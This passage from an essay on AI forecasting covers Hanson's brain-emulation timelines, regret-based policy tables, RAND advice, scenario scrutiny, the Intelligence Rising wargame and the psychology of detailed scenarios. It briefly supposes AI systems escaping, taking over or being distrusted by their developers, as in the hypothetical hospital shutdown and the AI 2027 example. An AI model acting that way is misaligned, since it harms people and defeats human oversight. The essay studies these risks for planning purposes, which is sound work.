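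Recording the activity is harder. Scientists' capacity to record it has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s, but they can cover close to a whole brain only in animals like worms and fruit flies. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, and a millionfold increase at that rate would take about 86 years. More money could shorten this considerably, since laboratories can run many instruments at once, and scientists may be able to infer what they can't record. The Allen Institute in Seattle says human brain emulation is "a few decades away".

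Models of insect-sized brains could arrive within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. They would be a great scientific achievement but could not do anyone's job, which fits Hanson's prediction that unfinished ems would be useless. Investors have accordingly put little money into brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. Total funding for basic neuroscience has been about half a billion dollars a year, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, which is as much as OpenAI takes in in about nine days at its 2025 rate.

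This evidence doesn't disprove the emulation hypothesis, but the hypothesis requires other AI to develop slowly. If the first em is at least 30 years away, ems come first only if nobody builds another kind of human-level AI before the late 2050s. If the chance of someone building one is a constant 1% a year, ems still have a 74% chance of coming first (0.99³⁰). At 5% a year, they have a 21% chance.

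### Why Hanson still favoured ems

This arithmetic also explains most of what Hanson has said since the book. In 2019, when he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, he told AI Impacts that earlier AI booms, from the 1930s to the 1990s, had also produced demonstrations that amazed people. He thought experienced researchers could tell that the field was not nearly finished. If the field has taken 70 years to get halfway, it is very unlikely to cover the other half in the next five.

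He also distrusted surveys in which AI researchers expected human-level AI within 40 or 50 years, because researchers gave dates about twice as far away when asked when most people would lose their jobs. This is a fair criticism of the surveys, but it doesn't tell us which of the two answers to believe.

Hanson also said he would be very surprised to find a researcher with broad experience who thought human-level AI was almost here. Sarma and colleagues report that by early 2026 some credible forecasters, including leaders of the main AI companies, expected it within one to four years. Company leaders have an obvious interest in saying so, and they may be wrong. But the expert opinion Hanson relied on in 2019 has moved a long way, while his own estimate has moved much less. In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he discussed reaching full human-level AI in the next 60 to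 90 years. In a blog post that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, he expected the economy to start doubling every few months or faster "sometime in the next few centuries", after a transition of about ten years.

If other AI takes 60 to 90 years and ems take a few decades, it is reasonable to expect ems first. Hanson wrote in The Blaze, when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news, that emulations were "a bit more likely" than language models to reach the human level first. This view follows from these dates and required no special knowledge of brain scanning. If trained models reach the human level in the 2030s, they will get there before ems even if brain science advances faster than anyone expects. The evidence on revenue, general ability and automated research points towards the 2030s, and brain science has not sped up enough to compensate.

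### Which comes first and which lasts

Hanson's 80% estimate that *The Age of Em* will be a useful guide is about something different from the claim "a bit more likely". He claimed roughly that, within a certain number of economic doublings after ems become as cheap as an ordinary worker, ems will for a time earn more than a certain share of world income, and that the book will describe that period well. He was willing to bet on this at even odds. Because the claim starts from the day ems become cheap, it can be true even if other machines reached the human level long before.

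He left the number of doublings and the share of income unspecified, which makes the 80% hard to judge. The claim is fairly modest if the share is 1%, but if it is 50%, ems would have to take back most mental work from whatever machines already do it.

The 80% rests partly on Hanson's argument that mental work is too varied for one technology to dominate all of it. Asphalt dominates because it is better than gravel for nearly every busy road, and he expected no kind of software to have such a uniform advantage. This is a good argument against expecting narrow programs to take over all mental work, but a general model weakens it because the same model can adapt to many uses. Mertens and colleagues found large differences between jobs in how often the same kind of machine succeeded, but success rates were rising across jobs.

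Trained models could help ems arrive. Most of the cost of mapping a mouse brain comes from paying people to check what software has traced, which is work that better software could take over. Ems might then appear much sooner than the old trends suggest, though still after trained models. They would have to compete with those models for jobs, so the cost of running a whole brain would matter more than whether it could do the work.

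If ems do find a lasting place, Hanson's theory of brain code suggests it will be in broad work that needs a lot of coordination, such as running a company. 80,000 Hours includes "AI still struggles to run a business" in its evidence from 2026. Hanson and almost everyone else would have predicted this, so it does little to favour his theory over the others.

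## How can decision-makers plan for several hypotheses at once?

A government may believe that trained models are the most likely route to human-level AI and be wrong. It can't wait to find out, because training inspectors and setting up insurance for people who lose their jobs both take years. The policy that works best under one hypothesis may also do very little under another.

### Choosing the policy with the least regret

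In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for such choices called *robust decision making*. In ordinary decision analysis, a planner gives each possible future a probability and picks the action with the best average result. Robust decision making is meant for people who can't agree on those probabilities. The planner uses a computer to test a policy in a very large number of possible futures, finds the ones where it fails, then revises the policy and tests it again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well across the whole range, even if it isn't the best in any single future.

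A common measure of this is *regret*, the gap between an action's result and the best result any available action would have produced in the same future. Wack's team at Shell used the same idea when it wrote scenarios in which the oil crisis came later, to see what preparing too early would cost.

Suppose a government has a fixed budget and three options. The payoffs below are invented, with the regrets in brackets.

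| Policy | Accumulated software | Single breakthrough | Trained model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of the largest developers | 2 (6) | 9 (0) | 7 (1) | 6 |
| Broad income insurance | 8 (0) | 1 (8) | 7 (1) | 8 |
| Some of each | 6 (2) | 6 (3) | 8 (0) | 3 |

If human-level AI comes from thousands of firms' software, inspecting the few largest developers achieves little, so oversight scores 2. If it comes from a breakthrough, nearly everything depends on one team's system, so overseeing that team scores 9. Insurance scores only 1 in that case, because the insurance scheme would survive only if whoever controlled the system allowed it. If it comes from trained models, there are a few developers to inspect and many workers to insure, so either policy does well alone and both together do slightly better.

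The regret of oversight under accumulated software is 6, which is the best payoff in that column, 8, minus oversight's payoff of 2. A planner who wants to keep the largest possible regret small picks some of each, because its largest regret is 3, compared with 6 for oversight and 8 for insurance. This mixture is the robust action here because its payoff is never more than 3 below the best, although other policies do better under accumulated software and under a breakthrough.

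A different payoff can reverse this result. Suppose half an inspectorate is too small to notice a breakthrough in time, so the mixture scores 2 in that column instead of 6. Its regret there rises to 7, and full oversight, at 6, becomes the better choice. This happens whenever the mixture's payoff falls below 3. The planner should therefore find out how many inspectors it takes to notice a breakthrough, but doesn't need to settle whether insurance scores 7 or 8 under trained models, because the choice is the same either way.

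Oddly, the ranking of policies by regret can also change when the planner adds an option that nobody intends to choose. Suppose someone proposes subsidies for software firms, which would have a payoff of 15 under accumulated software and 0 otherwise. The best payoff in that column is now 15, so every other policy's regret there rises by 7. The largest regrets become 13 for oversight, 8 for insurance, 9 for the mixture and 9 for the subsidies. By this rule the planner should now switch from the mixture to insurance, although neither has changed and she isn't going to pay the subsidies. She can check for this problem by removing the options nobody intends to choose and seeing whether the ranking stays the same.

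The rule also gives a far-fetched hypothesis as much influence as a likely one. If the planner had ruled out accumulated software and thought a breakthrough more than 25% likely, oversight alone would have a better average payoff than the mixture. The table has no column for ems because the first em is probably decades away and this government is planning for the next ten years. Leaving out that column is a judgement about probability, so the planner needs at least rough probabilities to decide which hypotheses to include.

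### RAND's advice on AGI

Sarma and colleagues recommend a similar approach in their RAND review, though they don't calculate regrets. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like 9/11 without first agreeing on how likely it is. They pick scenarios that are plausible, important and hard to cope with. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AI forecasts to build such scenarios, rather than as dates to plan around. In their experience, planning for a hard scenario often produces tools that also work in easier ones.

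They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a treaty or a new research programme would change that probability.

The review sorts policies by how much they depend on timing. Some are useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through a quite different technology. The review's examples are technical experts in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track their capabilities, and forums where countries can coordinate. Other policies, such as strict near-term safety requirements, make sense if the technology is close, while waiting to see what happens to jobs suits a longer timeline.

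The usefulness of the first group probably depends less on when human-level AI arrives than on what type of machine it is. A government team that has learned to test trained models would have to start almost from scratch with ems, and it would have no single system to test under the accumulated-software hypothesis. The team's legal right to enter and inspect a laboratory would still be useful for ems, and especially after a breakthrough.

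Sarma and colleagues match each kind of policy to the evidence that should trigger it. Security measures should respond to what a system can do in a laboratory, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. Support for research should continue whatever the forecasts are, since stopping and starting wastes money. Help for workers can wait until effects on jobs and wages are measurable, but governments must build the means to deliver it before then. They add that if AI quickly automated a broad range of office work, retraining might fail because there would be no comparable new jobs to retrain for.

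The review also recommends that governments decide in advance which observations would make them reassess their plans, such as the automation of more than half of AI research. But Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that would automatically set off a response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The right threshold is hard to specify years ahead, and people dispute what crossing it means.

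A threshold based on a test score can also become useless quickly. Sarma and colleagues report that leading tests often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models all score too high to be compared. A government that had tied a major policy to such a score might soon have to act, even if little else had changed. But officials can easily put off a reassessment that has no deadline. A government could avoid both problems by promising to decide within, say, 30 days of the observation, without committing to a particular decision.

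A common argument for preparing early is that it costs little if AI arrives late and saves a great deal if AI arrives soon. Sarma and colleagues accept part of this, but point out that the same argument could justify almost any amount of spending. Badly designed rules also do harm that is hard to see, since nobody can count the research that people never started. They propose starting with measures that are useful whether AI arrives soon or late, but admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of these measures won't be ready in time.

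The language models GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted the review and wrote most of its final prose. The researchers had to correct invented references, outdated facts and claims stated more confidently than their sources justified. Every co-author then checked every reference. They noticed no consistent slant in the errors, but considered that the models might share blind spots. Missing topics are harder to catch than false references. The review largely assumes that current investment and progress will continue, and mentions a long stagnation without examining its consequences. Its recommendations also consider different dates for AGI much more than different kinds of AGI.

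### Testing a policy by asking what happens next

A payoff table can contain numbers that nobody has thought through. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes a way to check them. Anyone who proposes a policy should try to write a plausible scenario in which the policy makes the world better, asking at each step what happens next. They should also ask whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

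While writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has a superhuman coder, the group found a problem in its own plans. Each country would have good reason to cheat, so a robust agreement needs technology for checking that the other side has paused, and much of that technology didn't exist. The group revised the earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop it. Finding the problem also changed which policies the group considered most urgent in the real world.

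Other proposals fail sooner. A call for "democratic" development of AGI may turn out to contain no plan. Someone who wants to beat China to AGI has to say what the United States would do with its lead in the year before China catches up. Retraining programmes have helped after earlier waves of automation, but if AI can do all office work, it may soon learn the jobs that people are retraining for. Making developers pay for the harm they cause might prevent some dangerous products, but it wouldn't help a company like OpenBrain in *AI 2027*, which has to choose between trusting a system it suspects and losing its lead.

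We can ask the same question about the income insurance in the table. Suppose 100 people each earn $50,000 and pay a tenth of it into a fund, which pays $25,000 a year to anyone who loses their job. If five people are out of work, the fund collects $475,000 and pays out $125,000. If 50 are out of work, it collects $250,000, a fifth of the $1.25 million it owes. It runs short once 17 people have lost their jobs. Under the trained-model hypothesis, the money that used to go to wages now goes to the owners of weights and hardware, so the insurance's 7 is justified only if the government can tax those owners. Some of them will presumably then move their data centres abroad, and the planner has to deal with that too.

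AI Futures Project treats having a plausible scenario as a minimum requirement, much as a city might require blueprints from every firm bidding on a building but wouldn't award a firm the contract just for having drawn some. Like Sandberg, the group warns that detail makes a scenario seem more likely than it is, and it adds that readers can't tell which details the author is sure of. It therefore plans to write several scenarios with different starting conditions. A reader objected that the equilibrium test fails when leaders act out of pride or on a whim, citing recent American tariffs. The group replied in a footnote that an author may let an actor behave irrationally but should say why.

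Scenario scrutiny starts with a policy and looks for how it could fail, whereas scenario planning starts with the range of possible futures. Comparing hypotheses requires both. For example, a pause agreed between two governments is a sensible policy to scrutinise if only a few companies can train the best models. Under the accumulated-software hypothesis, the pause would have to cover thousands of firms, and there would be no obvious moment to begin it.

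### How should researchers divide their effort?

Working out a scenario takes a lot of time, and few people do it. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson said these people should divide their effort roughly in proportion to how likely each scenario is, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. He thought the risk of a sudden AI takeover was getting far too much of the attention people give to the future, and scenarios like his own too little.

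He added that nobody knows how extreme a scenario's consequences are until someone has explored it. Researchers should therefore start by dividing their effort according to probability, explore each scenario, and then shift some effort towards the ones that turn out to be extreme. These shifts should be small, because the value of studying a scenario depends on how bad the outcome is and how much anyone could do about it at each stage, and both are very uncertain.

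Sandberg tested rules of this kind in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*, a post on his blog. In his model, only one scenario comes true, and the benefit is the square root of the share of effort that went into it. Four times the effort therefore brings only twice the benefit. Suppose there are two scenarios, with probabilities of 80% and 20%. The expected benefits are:

- 0.707 with an even split
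- 0.800 with all the effort on the likelier scenario
- 0.805 with effort in proportion to probability
- 0.825 with effort in proportion to the square of the probability, which gives the likelier scenario 94%

The last rule is the best one in this model. It favours the likely scenario more than Hanson's rule does, but gains very little by it. A short calculation shows that Hanson's rule, which divides effort in proportion to probability, would be best if each doubling of effort brought the same extra benefit. If the benefits levelled off faster still, researchers should spread their effort more evenly than that. Hanson's rule is therefore right for one particular rate of diminishing returns, and nobody has measured the actual rate.

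Sandberg quotes an earlier post in which Hanson argued that attention should be spread across scenarios more evenly than probability is, because the first people to study a scenario make the easiest discoveries. Hanson guessed that perhaps 100 times as many people worked on other kinds of AI as on ems, and thought it unlikely that other AI was 100 times as probable.

All this assumes that the researchers know the probabilities. When Sandberg replaced them with random guesses, an even split did best. When the estimates contained a little real information, the best power to raise the probabilities to was roughly four times the share of information in them. Hanson's rule uses a power of one, so by this estimate it suits researchers whose probabilities are about a quarter information. Sandberg concluded that people should explore as many scenarios as they can instead of crowding around a few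 favourites.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger objection in their newsletter essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. If estimates of the chance that AI kills everyone are too unreliable, estimates of the chance that human-level AI comes from a single breakthrough may well be too. But they also accept that governments have to set priorities, and observe that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. Splitting attention evenly between all conceivable scenarios would give an alien invasion as much attention as trained models. Decision-makers have to leave the invasion out, and their only reason for doing so is that it is very unlikely.

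Giving extra weight to every scenario whose consequences might be extreme also leads researchers to favour the scenarios they understand least. For example, according to *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the case that AI with the wrong goals could end humanity relies on abstract arguments, rough analogies and one example of intelligence evolving. Even if the real risk is tiny, it is hard to see how anyone could become confident of that. Economics can't predict much about a single dominant system, so the single-breakthrough hypothesis would always get the extra weight. Hanson's advice to explore first and adjust later reduces this bias only if exploration can produce reassuring answers.

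His rule also doesn't specify when to do the work. Hanson asked AI Impacts to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of preventing nuclear war or protecting citizens' privacy from the police. He argued that they would have achieved nothing, because they didn't know what the problems would look like. He thought AI was still at that stage in 2019, and that perhaps a dozen people should be asking whether it was time to start. That advice depended on his belief that human-level AI was at least a century away. Someone who expects trained models to reach the human level in the 2030s can accept his whole argument and conclude that most of the effort should go into those models now and that the study of ems can wait.

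### Exercises with players

In a wargame, unlike the methods above, each player or team pursues the goals of a role, such as a president or the head of an AI company. Each turn represents a fixed period of time. An *adjudicator* decides what happens when the players' actions interact. If one team tries to steal a model and another tries to protect it, the adjudicator may decide the outcome by judging their plans or rolling dice.

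*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes games by their length. In a decision game, players read a short scenario and explain what they would do. It takes an hour or two and often needs no adjudication. A tabletop exercise follows the consequences over several turns, usually with one facilitator. A full-scale wargame can last longer than a week, needs many staff and may take a year to prepare.

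Ryan Blough proposed such games for AI in *Wargaming AGI Development* (2022), a post on the forum LessWrong. People there kept asking for concrete stories about how AI might develop, and he thought a game would be a good way to get them. He borrowed an example from a teacher of military officers, whose students replayed the ancient war between Athens and Sparta. The students knew that the Athenian attack on Syracuse had ended in disaster, but four of the five Athenian teams attacked the city anyway. That decision usually looks foolish, but the teams had a good reason for it. Each explained that Persia was threatening its grain supply from the Black Sea and that there was plenty of wheat near Syracuse.

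Blough's main model was a game about future wars, with six teams of about five students. Before the fighting, they could spend up to $200 billion a side on about 75 items, from another aircraft carrier to an attempt at quantum computing that was unlikely to succeed. The American side spent a huge amount on quantum computing and got nothing for it. For AI, Blough wanted to expand the investment and diplomacy and cut most of the combat. Players might decide how much to spend on safety research or how secretive their laboratory should be, and see how these choices interacted.

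One reader doubted that such a game could be useful, since AI is much more speculative than war. He suggested running many games under different assumptions, but thought they would be very hard to design well. Blough agreed that the games would have no predictive power for now, but he expected them to produce concrete situations that people could compare with their own theories. He also expected them to make discussions faster, because all the players would have seen the same events.

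The roughly 25 tabletop exercises behind *AI 2027* served a similar purpose. AI Futures Project finds its exercise useful partly because every participant pursues the goals of a role, so the resulting stories are roughly in equilibrium. The published scenario is one story by a few authors, so it doesn't show how often the players reached either of its endings.

### What happened in 43 games of Intelligence Rising

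The longest published record comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours of play. Most games had 8 to 12 players.

Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represents two years, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, and decides how to divide its AI research. It can keep either choice secret. The teams commit to their choices without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then works out all the results at once. Each team has a budget and scores for diplomatic, military and cyber power, which affect its chances of success. A chart of technologies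 shows what the researchers must discover before they can build the most advanced systems. When a team switches on one of these systems, a roll of the dice usually decides whether it is safe, with better odds if the players have invested in safety research.

The games tended to develop in similar ways. The companies raced each other while telling governments that safety was important. Teams stole each other's research in nearly every game, and late in the game a theft could wipe out the leader's advantage. American and Chinese companies each sided with their own government. More than one team often finished an advanced system in the last turn, so the winner was seldom the only team to have one. In quite a few games, the side about to lose launched an attack to stop the other. China seized Taiwan's chip factories in around a third of the more recent games, which slowed AI progress but didn't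 stop it.

Agreements to slow down or to develop the technology jointly were rare, and teams often broke them in secret. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team with the finished system whether it wanted to delay because of safety concerns, and no team did, although many players worked on AI risk or were training to. The games that went well nearly always involved cooperation between governments, and some also involved a pause before anyone had built the most advanced systems.

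Oversight's payoff of 9 under a breakthrough assumes that inspectors can see what the leading team is doing, but the players often hid it. If deception lowers that payoff from 9 to 5 and the mixture's from 6 to 4, the largest regrets are 6 for oversight, 4 for insurance and 2 for the mixture. The mixture is still the robust choice, but insurance now ranks above oversight.

The results aren't a reliable guide to how often these outcomes would happen in the real world, though. The three facilitators had helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote up what they remembered. They had filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, well-educated Europeans and North Americans, and they had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. The designers also built some of the results into the rules. They made companies outpace governments unless the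 governments acted early, so it isn't surprising that governments were usually too slow. The finding that no team delayed is more informative, because the rules allowed a delay and the facilitator offered one. But players who have spent hours trying to finish a system may be keener to see what it does than a real company would be.

### Did any of these games compare hypotheses?

To compare hypotheses, a game would have to vary the type of AI while keeping the players' roles and the opening situation the same. Otherwise it shows only how people respond to one hypothesis.

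Intelligence Rising comes closest, because its technology chart leads to two kinds of advanced system: a single agent that pursues goals and Drexler's comprehensive services. The players' research determines which one they reach. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report whether games that led to services ended differently from games that led to agents. Even if they had, the comparison would be unreliable, because cautious players might prefer services and also be more willing to cooperate. The *AI 2027* exercises informed a scenario that assumes trained models.

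Blough's sources describe a better design. In some military games, one group plays a war with today's weapons and another plays the same war with new ones, so the designers can see what difference the weapons make. An AI version could give every group the same four teams and starting budgets, then randomly assign each group its technology cards. Under the single-breakthrough hypothesis, the cards would do almost nothing until one team found the key insight. With trained models, each card would improve many abilities at once, and a thief with enough chips could use a stolen model immediately. With ems, a brain model would be worthless until it was complete, and the finished ems could refuse orders.

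Such an experiment would need many games. Suppose the losing side attacks in 40% of games under one hypothesis and 60% under another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 95 games for each hypothesis, more than twice as many as the Intelligence Rising team ran in four years. Detecting a difference between 20% and 80% would take only about a dozen games for each. The facilitators would also need written rules for judging actions, since a facilitator who expects a breakthrough to cause a war could easily make that happen in the game.

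Keeping the teams the same also makes the comparison less fair to the accumulated-software hypothesis, which implies thousands of developers. The Intelligence Rising designers tried adding other teams in early versions, but found that players who could neither build advanced AI nor govern those who did had little to do. A game with two governments and two large companies suits the trained-model hypothesis quite well and could suit the breakthrough hypothesis. For accumulated software, the designers would have to replace the companies with something like a market, in which the facilitator sets prices and no single player can win the race.

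## Does working out detailed scenarios improve judgement?

Simple arithmetic suggests that detailed scenarios don't deserve much belief, even after someone has compared several or watched players act them out. If a scenario makes ten independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only 35% (0.9¹⁰). With twenty claims at 80% each, the chance is about 1% (0.8²⁰). *The Age of Em* and *AI 2027* each make far more claims than that, many of them less likely, so both are almost certainly wrong somewhere. Hanson allows for this in the odds he gives his own book.

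Critics of *AI 2027* often object that the whole scenario is unlikely to come true. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeats his earlier view that events have a very small chance of going exactly as described. The NESS (2026), a sceptics' blog, finds each of the scenario's basic elements plausible but doesn't think the whole is likely. Both are right, but the same is true of any equally detailed account of 2027, including one in which nothing remarkable happens.

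### How a scenario can be wrong and still useful

On average, most of these claims will still be true (nine of the ten, and sixteen of the twenty), as in the earlier example about Hanson's book. But this assumes the claims are independent, and in a story one event often leads to the next.

Suppose instead that ten events form a chain. Each has a 90% chance of happening if the one before it happened, and no chance otherwise. The chance that all ten happen is still 35%, but on average only 5.9 of them will. For a chain of twenty events at 80% each, the average is about four. *AI 2027* looks a lot like a chain, particularly from March 2027, when each model helps to build its successor. Hanson's predictions about cities, wages and marriage depend less on one another than on the same few assumptions about ems. If those assumptions hold, he could be wrong about marriage and still be right about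 most of the rest, but if they are false, most of his predictions will be wrong.

A scenario is useful only if it leaves readers with better probabilities or decisions than they would have had without it. Being right about most things isn't enough, because a scenario for 2035 could correctly predict that people will still marry and pay rent without teaching readers anything.

Forecasters often score probabilities by squaring the gap between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) and averaging the results. Lower scores are better. Suppose a reader has no idea about twenty claims and gives each 50%, which guarantees a score of 0.25. After reading a scenario, she gives each claim 80%, and sixteen come true. Her score improves to 0.16. If she had found the story so gripping that she treated every claim as certain, she would have scored 0.20 and lost almost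 half of that improvement. If only twelve claims had come true, her certainty would have given her a score of 0.40, much worse than the 0.25 she would have scored without reading the scenario.

People who write scenarios don't all want this kind of improvement. Wack wanted Shell's managers to question what they took for granted, so the fair test of his work is what they went on to decide. *AI 2027* states that its goal is predictive accuracy, and Lifland told AXRP that its overall timing was close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began, so we can judge it as a forecast. Under either test, though, a scenario does harm if people believe it much more than they should, and psychologists have good evidence that people do.

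### Detail makes a story easier to believe

The best-known experiment is in *Extensional versus Intuitive Reasoning*, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983). They questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that this would happen *and* that the Soviet Union would invade Poland.

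The invasion and the break together can't be more likely than the break alone, because the break happens in every case where both happen. Yet the forecasters' average estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the break alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine.

Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. This makes the result more relevant to scenarios, because someone who reads a detailed story usually doesn't have the bare version to compare it with. For example, "a large AI developer stops all training for six months" may sound unlikely. "A system escapes, shuts down a hospital, and a large AI developer stops all training for six months" may sound quite likely, even though it requires two more events.

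Tversky and Kahneman also found that the mistake was less common when people estimated counts instead of percentages. In a question about a health survey, about 65% of people made the mistake when estimating percentages, but only about 25% did when asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. A reader of *AI 2027* could try this by imagining 100 ways the next two years might go, counting how many include a theft of model weights, and then counting how many of those also include an arms race.

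People judge even a single event more likely after imagining it. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory did, though neither group had learned anything new about the candidates. A second experiment, about a university football team's next season, had a similar result.

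This effect can also reverse. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students read about an invented disease. When its symptoms were vague and hard to picture, students who tried to imagine having it rated themselves less likely to catch it. A scenario may therefore seem more or less likely because of how easy it is to picture, whatever the evidence for it. Most readers find it easy to picture an AI company in San Francisco and hard to picture a millionth-speed retirement in a data centre, so they start out biased towards trained models over ems before weighing the arguments.

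### Experts whose futures add up to more than 100%

An obvious response is to write several scenarios, so that no single one gets all the attention. Philip Tetlock tried this with experts and describes the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked them to estimate the probabilities of different futures for Japan and for Canada, including whether Canada would lose Quebec. They then worked through scenarios that led to those outcomes and estimated the probabilities again.

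Only one of the futures could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but after the exercise they added up to considerably more. Each future seemed more plausible to the experts once they had thought about how it might come about, and they raised its probability without lowering the others enough. The exercise most affected the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes had been the better forecasters in the rest of his research, but their openness to new possibilities made them easier to sway, and the scenario exercises made their forecasts less accurate.

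People comparing hypotheses about AI can make the same mistake. Suppose a reader starts by giving ems 5%, accumulated software 15%, a single breakthrough 20% and trained models 60%. She then reads a good scenario for each and raises her figures to 20, 30, 40 and 70%. Each may look reasonable alone, but they add up to 160%. If she scales them down to add up to 100%, she gets about 13, 19, 25 and 44%. She has moved 16 points away from trained models only because she read four stories. Rescaling helped the intelligence analysts in the test of Heuer's method, but it doesn't show whether this reader's original figures were better than the rescaled ones.

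She can avoid most of the problem by writing down her probabilities before she reads the scenarios, and changing them afterwards only where she can name evidence or an argument she hadn't known about.

### Where scenarios have helped

Other experiments are more favourable. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker studied the ranges business students gave for uncertain quantities. People usually make such ranges too narrow. When they say they are 90% sure a price will be between 40 and 60 dollars, they are wrong far more than 10% of the time. The students' ranges tended to widen after they worked with scenarios. Schoemaker thought scenarios could use one bias to counter another, because the detail that makes a story too believable also makes people take seriously a future they would otherwise have dismissed.

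His result and Tetlock's may have the same cause. When people imagine how an unlikely future might come about, they judge it more likely. This helps someone who had ignored that future, but it leads someone who had already given it a sensible probability to overestimate it. Tetlock's foxes probably had less to gain because they already considered many possibilities.

Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf (2013) studied a different bias: people often choose differently when the same facts are worded differently, for example when a project is described as having a 60% chance of success rather than a 40% chance of failure. In their experiment with management students, reported in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, scenario planning reduced this effect and improved decision quality by their measure. This benefit makes choices more consistent, but a manager who is no longer swayed by wording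 can still be badly wrong about what will happen.

The evidence on whether scenario planning reduces bias is mixed, as Abdelwahed and colleagues conclude. They also point out that a workshop usually produces only three to five stories, that it has time to consider only a few factors, and that the experts who run it tend to prefer the futures most familiar to them.

### One scenario or several?

*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Shardul Phadnis and colleagues, 2015) came closest to a direct comparison. In the study, practitioners judged long-lasting investments in transport. After using one scenario, they changed their opinion of an investment according to how well it did in that scenario. For example, if a new port would be busy, they judged building it more favourably. Using several scenarios did not reliably make them less confident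 in their judgements, but it did make them prefer more flexible investments.

Earlier experiments by Edward Hirt and Keith Markman (1995), reported in *Multiple Explanation*, suggest why the number matters. People who explain how one outcome might happen come to think it more likely, as in Carroll's study. Hirt and Markman found that this effect mostly went away when people also explained a second outcome. The second outcome had to be plausible, but it didn't have to be the opposite of the first.

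A single scenario mainly pulls people towards the future it describes. Several scenarios reduce that pull, but can leave people with probabilities that are too evenly spread and add up to more than 100%. Which mistake is worse depends on what they have to do. An official choosing between an inspectorate and income insurance could be badly misled by a single scenario, and would benefit from preferring flexible options. A forecaster who has to assign a probability to each future might do better without scenarios.

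Hirt and Markman's condition, that the alternative must seem plausible to the reader, is hard to meet for AI. If a reader thinks ems are absurd, a chapter about them will not make the reader less confident in the *AI 2027* scenario. A slower version of the trained-model hypothesis, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's, would probably reduce that confidence more, because most readers can picture it.

Judging a set of scenarios is harder than judging one. Abdelwahed and colleagues tested their scenario-writing program on the recent past. They gave it the relations among six countries on 1 January 2021 and let it combine up to five events. Across the eight scenarios it produced, five of the fifteen possible pairs of countries went to war. Three wars broke out among the six countries in the following five years, all between pairs from those five. Picking five pairs at random would have covered all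 three wars about 2% of the time.

After the wars had begun, the researchers chose which kinds of event the program could use, so hindsight may have helped. In another trial, on shipping, the program's scenarios included the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal and the diversion of ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. A large enough set of scenarios will contain almost any event, so scoring has to penalise larger sets. If the program's scenarios had included a war for each of the fifteen pairs, they would have covered every war without showing which pairs were more likely to fight.

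### Kahn, Wiener and Watkins

Experiments measure how scenarios affect people over an afternoon. Old predictions show how well detailed thinking about the future works over decades, though only a few have been properly scored.

Hanson's favourite example is *The Year 2000*, which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published in 1967. In a passage quoted by Slate Star Codex, Hanson says its forecasts were accurate on population, 80% correct on computers and communication, and 50% correct on other technology. These percentages come from Richard Albright's 2002 review of the book's list of a hundred innovations, all of which Kahn and Wiener had called very likely. If "very likely" means 80% or more, they were well calibrated about computers and communication but much too confident about other technology.

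Albright scored separate innovations, not the book's scenarios about world politics, so his results support Kahn and Wiener's judgement about technology but don't measure the quality of their scenarios. Hanson also cites a study that scored about a thousand published technology forecasts and found them clearly better than chance, even 10 to 25 years ahead. Those forecasts were also of single milestones with dates.

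Alexander's best example of a rounded picture of a distant society is an article from 1900 in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct, even though he was generous with vague or mixed claims. For example, he gave Watkins credit for predicting that better medicine would make Americans two inches taller, although Watkins also predicted in the same sentence that life expectancy would be fifty and that suburbs would entirely replace city blocks.

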